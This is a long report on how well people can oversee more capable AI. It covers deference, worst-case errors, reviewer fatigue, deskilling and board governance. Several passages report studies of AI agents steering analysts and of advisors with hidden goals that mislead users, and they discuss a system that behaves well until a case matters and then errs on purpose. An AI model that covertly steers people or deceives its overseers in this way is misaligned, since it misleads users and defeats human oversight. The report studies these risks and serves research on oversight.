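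The agent had less direct influence over the final recommendation, and the effect was not statistically significant. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

No analyst made a mistake merely by following the agent, since both options were defensible. The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An employer who wanted a competent analysis should have been glad that the analysts used the agent, but their judgements were not independent, and their written reasons would not have revealed this.

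The experiment may exaggerate how much agents steer people in ordinary use, because the researchers told this one to argue for a side. The analysts were also new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. But neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect, according to the Chinese report. Agents can also favour particular options without being told to. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick.

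Experts seem to resist relying on AI more when an answer can be plainly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they got less done.

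### When deference is justified

These results support deferring to a more accurate AI unless the reviewer has special information about the case, at least where mistakes in either direction do similar harm. The participants in the fact-checking experiment and the freelancers would have done at least as well by deferring more. Someone might even conclude that overseers should commit in advance to accepting the system's answers.

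But the AI's record, which is what justifies the deference, can conceal errors that are rare, correlated or deliberate.

Suppose an AI has handled 3,000 cases without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors were one in 1,000, it would have a clean record about 5% of the time. So the record is good evidence against rates above one in 1,000, but gives the reviewer little evidence about lower ones. A rate of one in 10,000 would produce a clean record 74% of the time. At that rate, a system that makes millions of decisions would make hundreds of serious errors.

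Correlated errors occur together, often because they have the same cause. Suppose ten teams analyse the same policy, and each has a 20% chance of choosing a misleading measure. If they choose independently, the chance that most of them get it wrong is about 0.6%. If they all follow the same agent's preference, and the agent is also wrong 20% of the time, that chance rises to 20%, and the ten matching reports will look like strong confirmation. Each team may have been justified in deferring, since its own chance of error is the same either way, but anyone who relies on their agreement loses the protection of ten separate judgements. The 91% figure suggests that this could happen without anyone instructing the agents. It could also happen to a reviewer who uses a second copy of the same model to check the first.

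A system that is trying to mislead its overseer could behave well on ordinary cases and make deliberate errors only when the case matters, so a long record of accuracy would be no reassurance about that case. People also find it hard to notice when they are being steered. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated the options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and these raised the odds that people preferred an inferior option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of people still called the two types of misleading advisor helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor.

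Those were consumers with no duty to check anything, and a reviewer on the lookout for deception might do better. On one of Xu and colleagues' three deception tests, which involved conversations with an AI that might have a hidden agenda, lay people were right 83.3% of the time and the AI reviewer 81.7%. A difference of 1.7 points on 60 items is too small to show who is better. But the people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI reviewer at noticing technical threats, so a person could add something here even without being more accurate overall.

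### Average accuracy and the worst cases

Average accuracy counts every error equally, so it is the wrong test for a reviewer whose job is to prevent disasters, though it is a reasonable one for a reviewer whose job is to get more student answers marked correctly.

If two systems each handle 10,000 cases, the more accurate one can still do more harm. The first might make 100 errors that each do one unit of harm, while the second makes ten, one of which does 1,000 units of harm and the others one each. The second would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99% for the first, but would do about ten times as much harm.

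By the same reasoning, a reviewer who lowers accuracy can still reduce total harm. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who corrects 30% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs, now works with an AI that is 99% accurate. In 10,000 outputs, the AI makes 99 ordinary errors and one catastrophic error. The reviewer corrects about 30 of the ordinary errors and spoils 297 correct outputs, a net increase of about 267 mistakes. If an ordinary mistake does one unit of harm and the catastrophe does 10,000, a 30% chance of preventing the catastrophe reduces expected harm by 3,000 units. The reviewer lowers accuracy by nearly 2.7 points but, on average, prevents about ten times as much harm as they cause.

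In this example, the reviewer would need to catch only about 2.7% of catastrophes to break even. If a catastrophe did 1,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, they would need to catch 27%. The value of the review therefore depends on how often the reviewer catches dangerous errors, which may be very different from how often they catch ordinary ones. A radiologist might be good at spotting faint bleeds that a tool has missed but have no chance of noticing that the tool has attached the wrong patient's scan.

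Most of the experiments on complementarity don't measure this, because they score every question alike. HealthBench goes a little further by also scoring the worst of a model's answers to a question. This matters because a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 conversations. OpenAI reported major improvements on this measure too, so the newer models' worst answers improved along with their average. But the measure doesn't show which of those worst answers a person would have stopped, and an overseer's value depends on that.

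In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers caught 5% of those that the classifier had missed. At that rate, a second check by a person would be worth having in the example where a catastrophe does 10,000 units of harm, but would do more harm than good where it does 1,000. A reviewer who objected only to outputs that looked dangerous would spoil far fewer correct ones, so the role could be worth having at a much lower catch rate.

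## Overseeing as a job: fatigue, boredom and quitting

Even if a reviewer is worth employing for the few disasters they prevent, someone has to be willing to do the job. Skilled people might plausibly refuse to spend their careers approving the work of a machine that outperforms them, but there is very little data on how many people leave oversight roles, let alone why. Researchers have mostly asked people how tired they are, whether they enjoy the work and whether they plan to look for another job.

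### What makes work rewarding

Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham, who studied motivation at work in the 1970s, proposed that five features of a job matter most. Skill variety is the range of abilities the job uses. Task identity is the chance to complete a whole piece of work from start to finish, and task significance is the effect of that work on other people. Autonomy is the freedom to decide how and when to do it. Feedback is information from the work itself about how well it is going. Hackman and Oldham combined workers' ratings of these features, each from 1 to 7, into a single score:

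motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Because the formula multiplies, a job with almost no autonomy or feedback scores badly however important it is. Suppose a radiologist used to read scans alone and now checks a tool that is right 99% of the time. With invented ratings, the score might change like this:

| | Reading scans alone | Checking the tool |
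| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill variety | 6 | 4 |
| Task identity | 6 | 3 |
| Task significance | 7 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 4 |
| Feedback | 4 | 2 |
| Motivating potential | 152 | 35 |

The score falls by 77%, but the sum of the ratings falls by only about a third, from 29 to 19. The sum may be the better guide, because Fried and Ferris's 1987 review of research on this model found that adding the ratings predicted people's reactions to their jobs at least as well as multiplying them.

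Skill variety and task identity fall whenever a machine does the main work and a person checks it, even if the machine performs badly. Autonomy falls when reviewers must justify overruling the system in writing, as they did in the Polish job centres. A wider capability gap reduces autonomy further, because a reviewer who knows that deferring is nearly always right has little left to decide. It also reduces feedback, because finding errors is the main way reviewers can tell that their checking works, and there are fewer errors to find.

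The effect on significance is harder to predict. A missed bleed can kill, so the job may matter as much as ever. But a radiologist who reads 100 scans a day with a tool that is 99.9% accurate will have an error to correct only about once every ten days, so on most days nothing they do will change a patient's treatment.

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people are motivated from within when their work satisfies their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). A stronger system seems to threaten the overseer's sense of competence most, because the overseer sees new evidence every day that the machine is better.

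Yet people often supervise others who outperform them. A football coach can't play as well as the team but still feels competent, because coaching contributes something the players don't. A reviewer who only gives a second, less reliable opinion on the same question lacks that source of pride. If these theories are right, the capability gap should do the most harm in jobs where the person repeats the machine's task.

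### Twelve experts and an AI grader

Faas and colleagues applied these theories to AI oversight in the workshops where experts checked a language model's grading. Only 12 people took part, aged 20 to 32, in four groups of three. All had graded student work before. After the 20-minute check, each group discussed the experience, then designed a better interface on paper in a second session.

Participants described feeling bored, tired, lazy and useless. Many had slipped back into grading the tests themselves, and one blamed the layout, which looked like that of the exams they used to mark. Others felt responsible for the grades without knowing what their responsibility covered. Some took this so seriously that they would have finished the checking in their free time.

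Participants' goals seem to have affected how they felt. One looked for answers that had received too many points, because this seemed the most efficient approach, and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail, a goal that made the work significant, and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. Both were checking the same system, so its accuracy can't explain the difference.

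Faas and colleagues organised these reactions using SMART, a model of work design that stands for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. Mastery includes understanding one's role and knowing how well one is doing, while tolerable means that the workload and conflicting duties stay manageable. All four groups wanted more contact with other people or with the AI. One invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange student answers with other graders. Two groups removed the button for accepting each grade because it tempted them to mark every test again.

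The researchers warn that improving one feature of the job can damage another. Freedom to choose how to check the AI's work can leave people unsure what their job is, and a chatty, human-like AI might satisfy a need for company but make its user less critical.

This is useful evidence about what makes such work unpleasant, but weak evidence about why people might quit, because nobody had held the job for longer than 20 minutes. There was no comparison group with fewer tests or a weaker AI, so participants may have been reacting to the number of answers rather than the quality of the grading. The groups' designs were also never tried out, so the workshops don't show whether they would have kept anyone interested.

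### Mental fatigue and the intention to quit

The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced it.

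In *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among workers with brain fry, 34% actively intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

This shows only an intention to quit, and the difference between the groups is neither very large nor very certain. If every respondent used AI, about 208 people had brain fry, and about 71 of them intended to leave. At the rate for everyone else, 52 would have, so the difference amounts to about 19 people. Sampling error alone could put the true gap anywhere between about 2 and 16 percentage points.

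The link between oversight and leaving is weaker still, because it is indirect, through fatigue. If heavy oversight doubled the share of workers with brain fry from 14% to 28%, and brain fry caused the extra nine points of intention to leave, heavy oversight would raise the share of all workers who intended to leave by only about 1.3 points. It could also make people want to leave for other reasons, such as boredom, but these figures don't measure that.

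This research also doesn't measure how far the AI outperforms the person overseeing it. Rogelberg's example of high-oversight work is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and the low-oversight example is having an agent complete administrative tasks. People would find the reading more tiring even if the model wrote worse than they did. The amount of AI work may also matter, since workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools but much lower with four or more.

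Julie Bedard, who co-wrote the study, told Axios that the researchers had noticed the problem in people "perceived as really high performers". Such people often take on more work and receive more job offers, and either could make them more likely to leave. Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. Such help may reduce the problem, but workers with helpful managers probably have other reasons to stay.

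### "Botsitting"

A larger survey comes closer to measuring whether people try to leave. For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half of them in the United States and a quarter each in Britain and Australia. On average, the workers spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the researchers' term for the work of making AI usable.

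Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports that frequent botsitters, defined as people who spend at least 40% of their AI time botsitting, were 73% more likely than other workers to be actively looking for another job. If 20% of other workers were looking, about 35% of frequent botsitters would be, or about 30% if the 73% refers to odds, which the paper uses for some comparisons. Looking for a job is a stronger sign that someone will quit than vaguely wanting to leave, but many people look without resigning.

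Botsitting is also much broader than oversight. The table combines the time spent on each part with how much more likely people were to feel worn out by AI for every extra 10% of their AI time that went on it:

| Activity | Hours per week | Increase in likelihood of feeling worn out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving the AI missing context | 2.3 | 25% |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | About 10% |
| Debugging its mistakes | 1.7 | 40% |

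Supervising took about a third of the time and was the least draining of the three. The most draining part, debugging, should shrink as AI systems improve. Much of the survey is therefore evidence that people dislike working with AI that isn't good enough. The "high AI achievers", who reported gains in both productivity and quality, spent more of their AI time botsitting than low achievers did (40% versus 33%), so botsitting can't always be demoralising.

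Some of the results suggest that people mind losing work to a capable machine. Just over half of the workers said AI had automated meaningful work they would have preferred to keep, as did 62% of the heaviest users. But 57% also wanted AI to automate more of their job than they expected it to. People seem to want AI to take over some tasks but not others, as Hackman and Oldham's model would predict.

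In the same survey, 69% of AI users admitted to at least one sign of disengagement, such as delivering AI work they couldn't explain or blaming AI for their own mistakes. Those who did were 3.8 times as likely to be job-hunting. Hinds and colleagues suggest that some of them had already started planning their next move, and so stopped putting effort into work they would leave behind. The link therefore may not mean that tedious checking leads first to carelessness and then to resignation.

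Job insecurity could also explain part of the link between botsitting and job-hunting. Heavy users of AI did more botsitting than light users, and more of them feared that AI would eliminate their role (51%, compared with 33% of light users). People who expect to lose their job have good reason to look for another, even if they don't mind the checking. The researchers adjusted their main findings for role, industry, demographics and how heavily people used AI, but they don't list this fear among the adjustments.

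Glean, the survey's publisher, also has an interest in the results because it sells software that connects AI to a company's data. Its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), attributes much of the wasted time to a lack of context. This interest doesn't make the survey wrong, but it may help explain why the researchers counted supplying context and supervising as one burden.

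### Managing agents at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working under employees' direction were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week, and if that output doubled, it would take the whole week.

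The employees have responded by doing more "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. So the staff do more than check output, and some of their new work probably uses a wider range of skills than reading output would.

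These figures measure time, not satisfaction or departures. Earlier interviews give a better idea of how the work feels. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. Another, who had programmed for 25 years, felt that an era had ended, because being good at programming was a core part of their professional satisfaction. One complained that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling".

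Others were happier than they had expected. One engineer had thought they enjoyed writing code but found that they enjoyed what the code let them do. On average, staff said that 44% of their work with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. People's reactions seem to have depended on whether they valued the craft or the result, so two equally skilled engineers might react to the same job in opposite ways.

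The respondents were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The models were also weaker then. More than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, so most were still supervising a system that needed their help.

In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI will be capable of 80% or more of their present job by 2030, while only 5% of US workers think this about their own jobs. Yet the company tripled in size in a year, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* ("Anthropic publishes internal employment report"). The prospect of being outperformed has evidently not stopped people from joining. But they may have come for the pay or the company's mission, and a workforce can grow even while many people leave.

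### Translators who correct machines

Translators have been correcting machine output for longer than almost any other profession. They call this work post-editing, and commonly complain that it is repetitive, leaves little room for creativity, and pays less per word than translating from scratch. If an agency pays 60% of its full rate for post-editing, a translator who used to translate 2,500 words a day would have to correct about 4,200 to earn the same.

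The clearest figures concern lost work and income. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in early 2024, 36% of the translators who responded said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said their income had fallen. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares local labour markets in the United States and finds that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. It estimates that, without this effect, about 28,000 more translation jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023.

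Neither result measures how many people resigned because they disliked correcting a machine. Translators who lose their clients may have no choice but to leave, and nobody can quit a job that no employer has created. For much of this period, a good professional also translated better than the machine. The case shows that oversight can become a worse-paid version of the work it replaces, but it can't separate the effect of low pay from that of being outperformed.

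### Chess players who direct stronger engines

Correspondence chess players oversee engines without being paid for it. Their international federation lets them consult these chess programs, which have been stronger than any human for about two decades. Players have days to think about each move, and they decide which lines the engine should examine more deeply and which of several nearly equal moves to play.

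When people compete by directing machines that play much better than they do, nearly every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. If 95% of games are drawn, a player with 16 games in a championship will average less than one win or loss, so careful supervision rarely changes a result. Some people still play, unpaid, which shows that directing a much stronger machine can be absorbing. But the people who still play are the ones who like it, and their number doesn't show how many others quit. They also choose their own pace and methods, which few employed reviewers can do.

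### Why radiologists stayed

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But in 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, but given the new places and rising pay, this was more likely because demand for scans outgrew the supply of radiologists than because radiologists were leaving.

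Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China for *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*. Burnout affected 40.9% of those who regularly used AI and 38.6% of those who did not. That small difference may partly reflect busier hospitals adopting AI sooner, and burnout does not always lead to quitting.

Radiology differs from translation mostly in how much work remains besides checking the machine. Most radiology tools look for only a few specific findings, so radiologists still interpret everything else, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures, which preserves much of the job's variety. Hospitals also still need a doctor to sign the report and have paid more for that doctor's time, whereas translation agencies used machine drafts as a reason to pay less.

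Radiology is therefore a good reason not to assume that people will leave a profession as soon as AI enters it. But AI has so far not outperformed radiologists at most of their job, so the field is a poor test of what happens when it does.

### Counting departures

None of these surveys followed overseers over time and recorded who resigned. A convincing study would compare people who check AI with similar people who do the work themselves, at similar pay and workloads. It would also compare overseers of stronger and weaker systems. Without that second comparison, a high resignation rate might only show that people dislike checking.

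Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 15% of ordinary workers resign in a year and that overseeing a stronger AI raises this to 20%. Researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few employers have that many people in comparable oversight jobs.

Resignation figures would also leave out people who stop overseeing but stay in their jobs. A programmer who is tired of approving commands can switch off the prompts, as many users of Claude Code have done, and someone who can't switch off the check can skim. Both are much easier than finding another job, so oversight could fail in an organisation where nobody has left.

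The job market can hide dissatisfaction as well. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. When companies hire less, unhappy overseers have fewer places to go, so a low resignation rate might mean only that they feel stuck. An oversight team can also shrink without anyone disliking the work, if the employer stops replacing people who retire or move on.

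## How the supply of competent overseers shrinks

A new overseer must be able to recognise the system's errors, and AI itself may make such people scarcer. Once a system does a task, people practise it less and their judgement weakens. They then catch fewer of the system's errors, and the capability gap between them and the system widens even if the system does not improve. Fewer people are fit for the role, and those who hold it have more reason to defer to the system, which leaves them with even less practice.

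### Losing a skill and never gaining one

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do or judge a task because a machine now does it. A radiologist who has read scans for 20 years may get worse at it after relying on a tool, but still has old skills to revive. A trainee who has always had the tool may never learn to read scans without it, and may not know what they are missing.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, cover both cases with one equation:

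change in experience = δ · E^γ · (P + σQ)^(1−γ) − d · experience

E is the time a person spends in education, P is the time spent doing the work, and Q is the time spent on simulated practice. σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well simulation substitutes for real work. γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, δ is how fast people learn, and d is how fast experience fades. Because the equation multiplies education by practice, someone with no real or simulated practice gains nothing, however much they study.

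Suppose that γ is 0.3, experience fades at 10% a year, and nobody uses simulation. The table shows what happens if AI cuts practice to a tenth, with 100 as the level that a person with full practice eventually reaches:

| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced, full practice | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Experienced, a tenth of the practice | 100 | 69 | 49 |
| Beginner, full practice | 0 | 39 | 63 |
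| Beginner, a tenth of the practice | 0 | 8 | 13 |

In this invented example, the experienced person still has about half their experience after ten years, while the beginner has a fifth of what normal training would have given them. An organisation could therefore get by on its older staff for years without noticing that nobody is ready to replace them.

### Endoscopists who got used to AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), took place at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI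 tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the tool arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. With this many patients, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

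The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have missed mostly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were too rare in the study to be sure of this.

It is much less certain that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, so readers cannot check whether they hurried.

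The mix of patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

The results with AI suggest the same thing. During the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% rate they had achieved earlier without it. If the tool helps at all, this drop is surprising. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether the tool was on or off.

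The doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves, nearly half of them without AI, so the study does not test what happens when a machine takes over a task completely. A change in how the doctors searched seems a more likely explanation than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they had AI, perhaps because they were waiting for the tool to mark something.

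van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this kind of change "skill reallocation". Doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. That may be good for patients while the tool works. It is less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer needs the ability to spot what the tool has missed. In their published reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as generating a hypothesis, and ask for trials to test it.

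### What later studies found

The main follow-up is Norwegian. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are comparable with the Polish ones only in how they change:

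| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group became significantly worse at finding polyps after losing the AI tool. The less experienced doctors did better with it but showed no clear improvement after losing it, since their apparent gain of 4.4 points disappeared when the analysis accounted for differences between doctors.

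The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are still consistent with a fall of about five points, and the difference between the two countries' results could be due to chance. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. But overseers are in the same position as the Polish doctors because they work with the system all the time.

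In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while weaker ones stayed about the same. However, Okumura's team included developers of the AI system, and doctors might have improved over three years anyway.

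A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a less comforting conclusion from the same data. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the tool draws doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. The study did not assign patients to AI at random, so the patients examined without it may have been sicker. But the letter raises a problem for all these studies, because a doctor could maintain a good detection rate by finding small growths while getting worse at finding dangerous ones.

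### Recruiters who learned the job with AI

Most of the evidence about beginners outside medicine is self-reported. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. All used generative AI at work, for example to write job descriptions and interview questions, or to summarise CVs and interviews.

Surati and colleagues found signs of deskilling at several levels of experience, with the most severe among juniors. One recruiter with a year's experience was trying to rely less on AI because she did not want to reach a point where "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT", yet she could not think of any task she should not give it. Another recruiter used AI to write screening questions about technologies she did not understand, and compared this to reading from a prompter. She knew proper training would have taught her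 more.

These recruiters still made the final decisions and felt in control, but the AI often determined what they saw. One recruiter who passed AI interview summaries to hiring managers said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. Someone who reads only the summary never practises picking out what matters in an interview, and so has little basis for noticing what the summary left out. A director with 27 years' experience said his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing that its seventh item did not belong. He could see the mistake because he had learned to assess candidates before the tools existed.

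Some recruiters also learned new skills from AI. One had ChatGPT write complicated spreadsheet formulas and explain why they failed, and can now write one kind of formula without help.

The finding about juniors rests on very few people. Only two of the recruiters reported two years' experience or less, and several did not give their experience. Surati and colleagues did not test anyone's skills or interview juniors who worked without AI, who might have felt just as unsure of themselves. They also worded a question about deskilling so that losing skills seemed normal, which may have made people more honest, or just readier to say they had lost skills.

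### Who trains the next reviewers

Junior employees traditionally learn to judge work by doing the routine part of it under someone more senior. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI is removing this training ground, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". It matters for oversight because, in their model, the cost of checking an output depends on the checker's experience:

cost of checking = wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ experience

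It takes milliseconds to learn that a program will not compile and years to learn how an investment in a start-up turns out. Experts can often use their experience to foresee the result instead of waiting for it.

Suppose the truth about an output takes ten hours to emerge, but a reviewer with an experience level of 5 can find it in a fifth of that time. At a wage of 100 an hour, the check takes two hours and costs 200. A reviewer with half the experience and the same wage would take four hours and cost 400. If a check is worth 300 to a firm, it will pay the first reviewer but will use the output unchecked if only the second is available. Experts may also become too expensive, because their wages rise with their experience. If their wages rise faster than their speed, each check costs more even though it takes less time.

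Each firm has good reason to let this happen. Giving junior work to an AI saves money immediately, while juniors the firm trains may later take their skills to a competitor. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the reduced hiring that companies described in Anthropic's interviews. The evidence does not yet show that the next generation will be worse at checking AI work, because that effect would take years to appear.

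A cut in training could take decades to cause a serious shortage of reviewers. For example, a profession might have 1,000 qualified reviewers, who train for ten years and then work for 30. If employers halved the number of trainees, the number of qualified reviewers would stay at 1,000 for ten years, then fall to about 830 by year 20 and 500 by year 40. Once employers noticed a shortage, they would need at least a decade to train more people.

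Experienced reviewers also help widen the capability gap by improving the AI. When they correct its output, their corrections can become training data for the next version, which then needs less help from reviewers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who refuses to take part gains little, because another will usually accept the paid work.

The argument holds only if people learn judgment by doing routine work. That is plausible for reading scans, where trainees need to see many ordinary cases to recognise an odd one, but less so for tasks such as formatting documents. A shortage of good reviewers would also raise their pay and so attract people to train, though higher pay won't help much if nobody can get a first job. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost work.

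### Does overseeing itself weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, supervising AI agents wears away the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work that supervision requires.

Their paper reviews existing research and contains no new measurements. Much of that research concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people whose job is to check the AI's work. For example, one study found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not test whether they had become worse at judging essays. Full-time reviewers might keep that ability because they use it all day. The evidence better supports the claim for people who do both jobs, such as programmers who let an agent write their code and then have to review it.

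"Degrades" also covers changes that last for very different lengths of time. A reviewer who is tired after 50 approvals may recover overnight. One who has stopped programming may need months to regain their old skill, and one who never learned would have to start from the beginning. Mitchell and colleagues have good support for fatigue and some for declining skills, but their claim about people who learn with AI from the start rests mainly on argument.

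Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the AI itself harder to oversee. Developers often train systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next reviewers less careful. They call this a "potential" loop and give no example of anyone observing all of it. Developers could break it by checking the approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them.

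### Learning from a stronger system

Professional Go players show that people can get better after a machine overtakes them. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In a study published in 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a program stronger than any human to score 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better moves after such programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier novelties.

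Go players had close to ideal conditions for learning. They choose every move in a tournament themselves, so the programs did not reduce their practice. After a game, they can compare their choices with a program's and see at once how much each mistake hurt their position. They are also experts with a strong reason to study, which may matter as much as the technology. In the Japanese endoscopy study, the doctors who improved were likewise those who were already good.

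An endoscopist using an AI tool gets help at a worse moment for learning. The tool marks a growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor may never find out whether they would have seen it. That might explain why the less experienced Norwegian doctors kept no clear benefit, but this may not hold for all beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared how six endoscopists performed independently after training and found that those who had trained with AI did better. With so few people, differences in talent or teaching could easily account for that.

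Most reviewers of AI output work under much less favourable conditions than Go players. They see the system's answer before working out their own, they seldom learn whether they were right to accept it, and their employers usually want them to check the next item rather than study the last one. Even the Go players are still far weaker than the programs they learn from. They can often recognise a good move once a program has shown it to them, but they could not reliably referee a dispute between two such programs.

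## Company directors and the oversight of AI

A board of directors governs a company on behalf of its shareholders. Many of its members are outside directors, who serve part-time and don't otherwise work for the company. Directors oversee management, the executives who run the company, so they oversee AI only indirectly. Unlike reviewers who have lost a skill they once had, most directors have never read a scan or written the kind of code their company's AI now produces, and nobody expects them to.

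The board of a hospital company that uses the tool for finding bleeding in CT scans could require a radiologist to sign off every scan before it leaves the department. It could also ask management how many bleeds the tool and the radiologists missed last year, and make sure a named executive is accountable for the result. PwC's guide *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) advises boards to have management define where human judgement is "non-negotiable" and when a person must approve, review or override an AI's output. McKinsey's *The AI reckoning*, based partly on interviews with directors from 75 boards, adds rules on which incidents must reach the board and how fast.

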